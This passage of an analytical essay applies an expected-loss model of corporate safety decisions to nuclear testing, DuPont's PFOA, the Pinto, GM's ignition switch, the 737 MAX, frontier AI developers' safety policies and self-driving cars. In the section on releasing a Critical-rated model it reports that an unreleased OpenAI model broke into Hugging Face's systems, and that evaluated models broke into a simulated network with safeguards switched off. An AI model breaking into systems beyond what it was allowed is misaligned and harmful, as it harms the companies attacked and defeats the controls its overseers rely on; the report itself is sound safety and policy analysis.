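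(chance of being caught in time) ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1)

or about 32%. With 12 months to catch the cheat, inspectors need to be able to find a violation at a rate of 0.032 a month. The countries would pay for up to 0.056 a month, at which point monitoring uses up everything they gain from cooperating.

The time available shrinks during the pause. Chips keep improving and accumulating, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster.

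| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement can last until month 25.5. More equal rivals have less time, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

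These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. If the payoffs are based on the scenario's own risks instead, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart it isn't believable until month 6.1. The agreement then works only until month 10.4.

A 32% chance of catching a cheat is also a low standard for national security. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need six times as much monitoring at the start, far more than the countries in the example would pay for.

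The chance of catastrophe depends even more on what happens after the pause. With a two-year mutual pause, it is 7% if the first country to finish makes both systems safe, for example by defending against the other country's system, and 79% if the follower's development is still dangerous after the first country finishes.

### The Trinity test

In July 1945, the United States tested the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Some physicists feared that the heat might make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations.

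About 2.3 billion people were alive, so Compton's reported cutoff of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. A government that expected the bomb to shorten the war could easily have accepted that risk. But Nautilus traces the cutoff to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and says only that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met it.

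The surviving calculations did not give a probability that the air would ignite. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, which compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation and found that the losses were always larger. The scientists made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure, but still wanted further research. Time reported that Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, later told a Senate committee that ignition was extremely unlikely.

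Rivalry explains the start of the project better than the date of the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But Germany had been defeated two months before the test in July. The United States was still at war with Japan, and President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the project kept to a strict timetable because it had to produce the bombs before the war ended. The government therefore stood to gain a lot from testing at once, even without a rival close to building its own bomb.

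Waiting would also have had a different benefit from the one in the worked case. Another year of calculations could have shown whether the fear was justified, but could not have made the air less flammable, so a delay was worthwhile only if there was a real chance that the fear was justified. For AI, further work may make the system itself safer, but scientists have no equally well-tested laws for calculating the remaining risk.

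### AI targeting in the Iran war

The use of AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war is relevant to the claim that states give little weight to harm abroad. It fits the calculation for a state without a rival, because the state gets the military gain while the victims of a mistaken strike are mostly foreigners with little chance of suing. The case is much weaker evidence about the AI race, because the two sides were fighting a war, not competing to build AGI.

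The same decision would fit a government that cared about foreign civilians but believed AI made targeting more accurate. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what commanders believed about the system's errors and how often human analysts made similar errors. They would also need to count the strikes. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong target, a system that lets an army make 1,000 strikes instead of 100 raises the number of mistakes from one to ten, even if it is as accurate as the analysts it replaced.

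## Testing the model against products sold with known dangers

A firm that follows the expected-loss formula keeps selling a dangerous product if the safer choice would cost it more than it expects to pay for the harm. Lawsuits and official inquiries have made public the files of several companies that knew of a danger, so we can compare their decisions with this prediction. The catastrophes in these cases killed dozens or hundreds of people, or made thousands ill.

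### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont made Teflon using PFOA, a toxic chemical that doesn't break down in nature and builds up in human blood. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses company documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct a decision that DuPont's executives made in May 1984.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two had defects in their eyes and nostrils. In 1984 it quietly tested tap water near its West Virginia plant and found PFOA in it.

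The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or change nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They changed nothing, and the company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, in 1984 money.

| Quantity | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $1.1bn |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 nearby residents | $369m |
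| Penalties that DuPont later paid | $100m |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8m |

The harm estimate counts only six diseases and leaves out damage to the environment and harm to people who lived farther away. Even so, it is about 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so the incinerator was clearly the best choice for society.

Stopping would have cost DuPont far more than the penalties, so the formula predicts that the company would continue even if certain to be caught. The incinerator was worth building only if the chance of being caught and punished was above 18.8 ÷ 100, or about 19%.

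The penalties look small because they came so late. DuPont agreed to pay or finance about $470m in 2005 and another $670m in 2017, 33 years after the decision. At the 9.8% discount rate that Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar paid after 33 years is worth less than five cents. DuPont could afford these sums, so it wasn't judgment-proof. Delay and the low chance of punishment were enough to remove its incentive to avoid the harm.

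The 19% depends on several assumptions. This table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of punishment above which the incinerator pays |
|---|---|
| As published | 19% |
| The incinerator runs only until 2013 | 15% |
| Interest rate of 13.5% instead of 9.8% | 27% |
| The incinerator prevents only half the penalties | 38% |
| All the later settlements listed below count | 11% |
| The penalties arrive ten years sooner | 7.4% |

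The published cost of the incinerator matches the cost of running it forever. The 9.8% is the interest rate on three-month government debt. The ten-year rate, 13.5%, suits such a long delay better. The incinerator might also have prevented only some of the penalties, because DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years.

DuPont and the companies that split from it have also kept paying since 2017. ConsumerAffairs' *Chemical giants to pay $875M in New Jersey PFAS settlement* lists settlements of $1.19bn and $110m in 2023. In June 2026, Chemours, which took over DuPont's PFOA business, agreed to a federal settlement worth at least $450m, according to the Associated Press's *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M in penalties* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal court approves settlements that will pay New Jersey $2.5 billion* (2026) reports that in August a judge approved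 payments of $875m over 25 years, plus $1.2bn of cleanup. These settlements also cover other sites and related chemicals, so the 11% overstates their effect on the 1984 decision.

### What DuPont's executives expected

Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put the chance of punishment below 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. The family that first sued found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own staff wrote candid emails without realizing that company servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs spent $70m of their settlement on a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be only about 6%.

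But 6% is only the chance of getting caught in this way. If there were four independent ways to be punished, each with a 6% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 22%. The executives may well have thought the risk was below 19%, but this argument doesn't prove it.

The documents also do not show anyone making the calculation. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, and omitted important findings. Shapira and Zingales also rely on a remark that PFOA was the company's "number one legal issue", which they date to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the remark is weak evidence of what executives expected in 1984.

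Better evidence comes from how DuPont treated its workers. It set strict exposure limits for them and moved women out of the PFOA unit, but the 1984 memo didn't discuss safe levels for the neighbors. The formula predicts this difference, since workers could trace an illness to the plant much more easily than people who drank the water could. Concern for colleagues could also explain it.

### Why nothing deterred DuPont

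People can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. Bilott's clients, a farming family, became suspicious in the mid-1990s because their cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. DuPont had made people less likely to find out about the chemical. One of its lawyers taught employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail, and in 1991 executives declined to fund a health study, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Plaintiffs' lawyers usually have to finance such cases themselves, so they avoid long ones and often accept secrecy in return for a larger settlement. Bilott's firm, however, paid him a salary throughout almost 20 years of litigation.

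Regulation depended on DuPont's own reports. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont held most of the evidence. DuPont's own limit for PFOA in the community was one part per billion. After the farmers complained, a team appointed jointly by DuPont and the state regulator raised it to 150. The state official who had signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

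The threat to executives' reputations was weak too. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. News coverage didn't name the business executives involved in the decision. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

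### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto, a small car that Ford launched in 1970, had a fuel tank that could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had crash-tested the car more than 40 times, and that the tank had ruptured in every test above 25 miles per hour except when engineers had altered the car's structure.

Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) also includes figures from an internal Ford memo. The memo valued 180 burn deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5m. Preventing them would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137m.

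The memo containing this calculation concerned fuel leaks when cars roll over, not rear-end collisions, and covered far more vehicles than the Pinto. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote it for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new standard, and took the value of a life from the regulator. He found no sign that Ford used it to design the Pinto, although the popular account says Ford used it to decide that accepting deaths in Pinto fires was cheaper than preventing them. He also cited an official count of 27 deaths in rear-end fires, far below the hundreds in the popular account. The trade magazine WardsAuto, which had repeated that account, later cited Schwartz to correct it.

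Schwartz accepted that Ford had turned down inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's tank. But the famous memo is poor evidence that Ford made that decision by comparing their cost with its expected legal bills. The memo adds up society's losses, including those of the victims, so it is closer to a social planner's calculation than to a selfish firm's.

Ford's memo fails as a planner's calculation because it values a life too low. With its other figures unchanged, the $11 improvement is worthwhile if a life is worth more than about $690,000. The value that Shapira and Zingales use for 1984 is about $1.5m in the prices of 1973, the year of the memo, so using it would reverse the memo's conclusion.

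In 1978 a California jury awarded $125m in punitive damages over one Pinto fire, and the judge cut the award to $3.5m. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars that year. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide. The maximum fine for that charge was only $30,000, according to the law professor Richard Epstein.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014, General Motors recalled 2.6 million small cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. International Business Times reported that some engineers had known about the problem since 2001 and that the recall cost $1.7bn. According to World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet, internal documents showed that managers had refused a replacement part for financial reasons, though it would have cost less than a dollar per car.

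Installing a better switch in every car as it was built would therefore have cost at most $2.6m. That would have been worthwhile for GM if the switch had even a 0.2% chance of preventing the recall. GM also paid $900m in 2015 to settle a federal criminal case, and its compensation fund paid about $595m for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. A firm that followed the formula and understood the danger would have installed the better switch.

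Committees at GM studied the faulty ignition switch for 11 years, but Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, found that many of the people responsible had not understood the danger. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, summarized his findings in Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure*, saying that experienced safety engineers didn't realize the airbags would fail if the switch moved. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas's finding that although everyone was responsible for fixing the problem, "nobody took responsibility".

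By 2011, GM's outside lawyers were warning of costly verdicts, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM still didn't find the cause until an expert working for a law firm suing the company X-rayed two switches from different model years and found that they differed. An engineer had changed the part without telling his colleagues.

Valukas found no evidence that any employee explicitly traded safety against cost. The Center for Auto Safety objects in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he interviewed nobody about the choice of the weaker switch in 2001. His finding is therefore better evidence about why GM took so long to fix the cars than about why it built them with that switch.

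### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. In October 2018, a Lion Air plane crashed after this happened, killing all 189 people on board. On 3 December, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, completed a risk analysis that, according to FlightGlobal, projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 planes if nobody corrected the flaw. The FAA had told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA then grounded the fleet.

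Fifteen projected crashes were a weaker reason to ground the planes at once than they sound, because the projection covered 30 to 45 years, according to Gizmodo, and fewer than 400 of the planes were in service. Under the same assumptions, the chance of another crash between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was only about 1%. The projection implied about 195 deaths per crash, so the expected loss in that period was about two lives, or $20m at $10m per life. Grounding the fleet for three months would have cost the airlines far more.

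The weak input was the FAA's assumption, reported by AIN (2019), that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds. When the FAA made this assumption, two crews had already faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air plane, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times as high, and the chance of a crash within those three months would be about 40%.

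The FAA could reasonably expect its warning to help later crews, though not necessarily to bring failures down to 1%. The agency said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to warn pilots (Roll Call, 2019). A National Academies of Sciences expert panel later recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's method, according to The Columbian, although the agency refused to discuss this analysis with the panel.

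Boeing had an earlier warning. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each plane if the FAA required simulator training.

Even for 300 planes, that discount would have totalled $300m. In early 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18bn. If better training would have prevented the crashes, avoiding the training made financial sense only if the chance of such a loss was below about 1.7%. Boeing could afford to pay, and investigators find the causes of plane crashes quickly, so it had much stronger incentives to be careful than DuPont did. The more likely explanation is that Boeing's managers thought the danger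 was very small.

In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5bn, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken that agreement. A 2025 deal required it to pay or invest a further $1.1bn, and a federal judge dismissed the charge that November despite objections from victims' relatives.

### Calculation or drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule.

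Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to hold back hot gas. In 1981, engineers found that the gas had damaged one. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage and classed it as an acceptable risk. More damage appeared on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their data were inconclusive, and managers overruled them.

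The earlier flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

Lee and Ermann (1999) similarly argue in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto was a routine result of the work of separate departments, in an industry and under laws that treated such risks as normal.

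The two explanations differ most clearly when a fix is cheap and would probably save the firm money. A firm that calculates should make the fix, while one that drifts may not notice that it needs to. GM's switch fits drift much better. DuPont fits calculation better, because leaving out the incinerator plausibly benefited its shareholders and the company took more care where victims could trace the harm. Boeing is harder to classify. It had a financial reason to avoid training, but a company that understood the risk is unlikely to have risked $18bn for a few hundred million.

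Incentives can also influence what an organization learns. DuPont's refusal to fund a study kept its executives uncertain about how dangerous PFOA was, which made it easier to keep using the chemical. A model can include drift by letting managers' estimate of the risk fall after each uneventful year.

### Why firms may avoid writing the calculation down

Jurors may punish a firm for carefully weighing the costs and benefits of safety. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a car accident case and varied whether the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. Those who read about such an analysis were more likely to award punitive damages, even when the analysis was sound. Awards also rose when the company had put a higher value on life, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point.

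A boy died in 1994 after falling from a Chrysler minivan whose rear door latch had opened. A new latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Chrysler thought the defect posed no significant risk, but the jury awarded $250m in punitive damages, which an appeals court later overturned. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare the per-vehicle cost of the fix with the death that occurred and ignore how unlikely the death was beforehand.

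MacCoun replies in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Pinto memo. Mock jurors who read a short description also don't hear full arguments or deliberate as a real jury does. In a later experiment, reported by Viscusi in *Punitive Damages*, awards depended on how the company presented its analysis.

If Viscusi is right, a firm has a reason either not to analyze a risk or to leave no record of the analysis. Missing documents are therefore weak evidence that the firm did no analysis. DuPont taught its staff to avoid a paper trail, and a 2008 GM training presentation listed words to avoid in reports, including "defect". Valukas found no explicit trade-off at GM, but this is weaker evidence that none was made than it would be at a company whose staff wrote freely.

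### The cases nobody hears about

We can't infer from these cases how often firms go ahead despite a known danger, because we know about them only through disasters and lawsuits. Suppose 1,000 firms each discover a serious danger and 900 of them fix it. If a tenth of the remaining 100 products cause a public disaster, the public learns of ten cases, and the firm went ahead in all of them. The public would also learn of ten cases if only 100 firms had discovered a danger and none had fixed it.

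The selection also affects what the files contain. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents that help prove a firm knew of the danger, so a memo in which an engineer persuaded managers to fix a different problem is unlikely to become famous.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its wealth and good reputation should have made serious misconduct unlikely. The case is therefore a strong test of whether deterrence can fail, but it doesn't show how often it fails, and they make no claim about how common such misconduct is.

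Records that companies must produce before any disaster are a better starting point. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had previously withheld. It received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. This suggests that firms often hid what they knew, and supports the view that DuPont had little reason to expect detection. But the count doesn't show how many of those firms had already made their products safer.

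Researchers can also compare firms that faced the same danger. Around 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA, after one of its employees reported concerns to the regulator. DuPont responded by making the chemical itself. Two firms are too few to estimate how often companies give up a dangerous product. A study that followed every company using a chemical from the date its danger became known would at least include those that stopped.

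## Testing the model against AI developers and self-driving car companies

AI developers publish rules about dangerous AI systems before any disaster, so we can study their decisions without waiting for a lawsuit to make their internal documents public. Each decision is evidence about a particular term of the model, such as the danger that waiting would remove, the loss the firm expects to bear, or the weight it gives to its rivals.

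OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, much like the disaster in the worked case. Anthropic's rules also cover threats to human existence. Self-driving car companies face much smaller losses, usually one or two deaths at a time, but these happen often enough to count.

### What stops a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company names such abilities and lists what it must do once a model has one, but none states a cutoff risk as a probability. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

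| Developer | What stops a release | What a competitor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It must keep up its existing protections against weapons misuse and publish reports on whether benefits justify risks. It promises to delay in only two situations. | One promise to delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead. The other applies only if all close competitors are careful. |
| OpenAI | A model rated High must wait until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development. | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. |
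| Google DeepMind | A model that reaches a critical capability level must wait until an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. | Google DeepMind may follow its own rules only if other developers adopt similar ones. |

Anthropic's reports come closest to the general rule, because in them the company weighs a model's risks against its benefits to the world, as a social planner would. In the worked case, the planner's cutoff risk was 4% and the firm's was 20%. Unless a developer states its cutoff as a number, outsiders can't tell whether it is using a planner's cutoff or a firm's.

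### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind added its clause in February 2025. OpenAI added one with four conditions in April. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

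Anthropic made the largest change. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Since 2024, a footnote had already allowed an exception to the promise, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

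Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for stricter requirements. So the company gave up the promise around the time when keeping it might have become expensive. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

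Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Polborn's model makes the same assumption, which is plausible for misuse because a terrorist can try another chatbot if the first one refuses. If the rival's model is just as capable, a developer that waits alone removes almost none of the danger, so p₀ − p₁ is close to zero.

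The argument is weaker for accidents that start inside one company, because a firm that waits a year removes its own 0.75 percentage points of risk whatever its rival does. This makes a competitor clause easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses cover both.

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply to models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold, judging by the models it expects to build. The first promise applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, in which case Anthropic promises to match them.

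Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is what models of racing are mostly about. The second promise resembles the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it requires evidence about every competitor. If there are five competitors and each has an 80% chance of providing good enough evidence, the chance that all five do is 33%.

### The delay of November 2026

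On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed down anyway. It had postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the decision. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

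Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During such a pause, a company can still use its new models internally, which also counts as deployment. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model internally to develop stronger ones.

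Amodei's reasoning fits the general rule better than it fits a simple cutoff. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that developers can change the odds. The decision then depends on how much extra time can reduce the risk. He still opposes a full stop, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, thinks the benefits are great, and believes that safe AI is possible.

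Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic loses about 6% of that time. Gan's racing lab would demand about a twelfth as much safety for a delay of two to three days as for a month's delay.

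The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them.

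The length of Anthropic's delay is a better measure of what the company gives up than of how much it reduces risk. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the risk could fall a lot even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers may care about a six-week wait for a better product even if the frontier of research hardly moves.

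Moving staff may cost Anthropic more than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves are better evidence than the delay of how much weight Anthropic gives to safety, because those people could have been making the next model more capable.

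### Releasing a model rated Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a similar choice after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also found that a different system, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber risk. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

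OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also isolated its test environments more strictly, tightened limits on its models' network access and permissions, and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

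OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which it rates Critical for cyber risk. The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to release such a model if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk small enough, during development and after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched the safeguards off, so its test supports the rating but doesn't show how dangerous the released products are.

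The remaining risk depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. Safeguards that stop 98% of attempted attacks let through twice as many as safeguards that stop 99%, and most tests could hardly distinguish the two. The release therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to rely on its own estimate of this small remaining risk, but not whether the estimate was low or the expected profit was high.

### What investors hear

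Companies that sell shares must tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, a rival AI developer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words on risk, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, used milder language in its annual report for 2018, warning that AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges that might hurt its brands.

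These warnings are evidence of what a company could lose, but not of how likely the loss is. In one of them, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic, even if its own models did not cause it. This supports the worked case's assumption that rivals share the loss from a disaster.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. If investors had thought the company would lose a large prize by waiting, the shares should have fallen. Investors may have expected better security to protect the company's value, or taken the delay as a sign that the company could slow down without losing much.

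The rise is weak evidence for any of these explanations. To measure the effect of an announcement, economists subtract the movement of the whole market and compare the rest with the share's ordinary daily swings. Anthropic had listed on 19 November, so its shares had only six earlier days of trading, far too few to estimate their ordinary swings. Rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating that weekend.

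### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a better test of the loss term, because crashes are common enough to count and the penalties are public.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, although employing a second operator costs little compared with a fatal crash.

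Uber settled with relatives within two weeks and stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which had designed the system, but the operator, who had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The lack of charges against the company lowers q, the chance in the formula that the firm is held liable, though the settlement and the pause in testing were still losses for Uber.

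The main loss for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was its permission to operate. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and the company soon stopped driverless service everywhere.

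Cruise's fines came to only about $2.1m, and it reportedly paid the victim $8m to $12m. But General Motors, which had spent more than $10bn on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. An analyst who counted only fines and damages would have badly underestimated what Cruise had to lose. Discounting can't explain Cruise's conduct, because it lost its permits within weeks, whereas DuPont paid its first large settlement decades after its decision. Cruise's managers may have thought such a crash very unlikely, or expected that regulators wouldn't learn the details.

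A verdict against Tesla shows how punitive damages can make up for a low chance of liability. Tesla's Autopilot system assists a human driver, who remains responsible for the car. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed one person and seriously injured another. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43m, and the jury added $200m in punitive damages. The total was about 5.7 times Tesla's share of the harm, which would give it the right incentive if victims won about 18% of similar cases. Because the verdict came more than six years after the crash, a firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year would need to lose about 32% of such cases to have the same incentive.

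Tesla had won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, so it lost one of these three trials. One in three isn't a good estimate of q, because many cases settle and some victims never sue. The verdict was only about 0.02% of Tesla's market value of roughly $1tn, so even several such verdicts would hardly threaten the company.

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has the best evidence on the benefits of deployment. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles, through September 2025. A joint study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over an earlier 25 million miles. If these figures hold as the service grows, waiting would mean more deaths as well as less profit, so Waymo's revenue understates the gain from deploying now.

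Evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Road deaths happen every day and self-driving cars are among the most closely measured AI products, yet their risk of causing deaths is still hard to establish. Release data is therefore unlikely to establish the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

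Shared software can also repeat one mistake across a fleet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that had let its cars illegally pass stopped school buses. A good average record didn't rule out this kind of fault, though Waymo could correct every car with an update.

### Competition or belief?

These decisions support two explanations of how fast firms deploy AI. One is that firms see the danger but fear losing to rivals. The other is that they believe the benefits are large and that they can keep the risk small.

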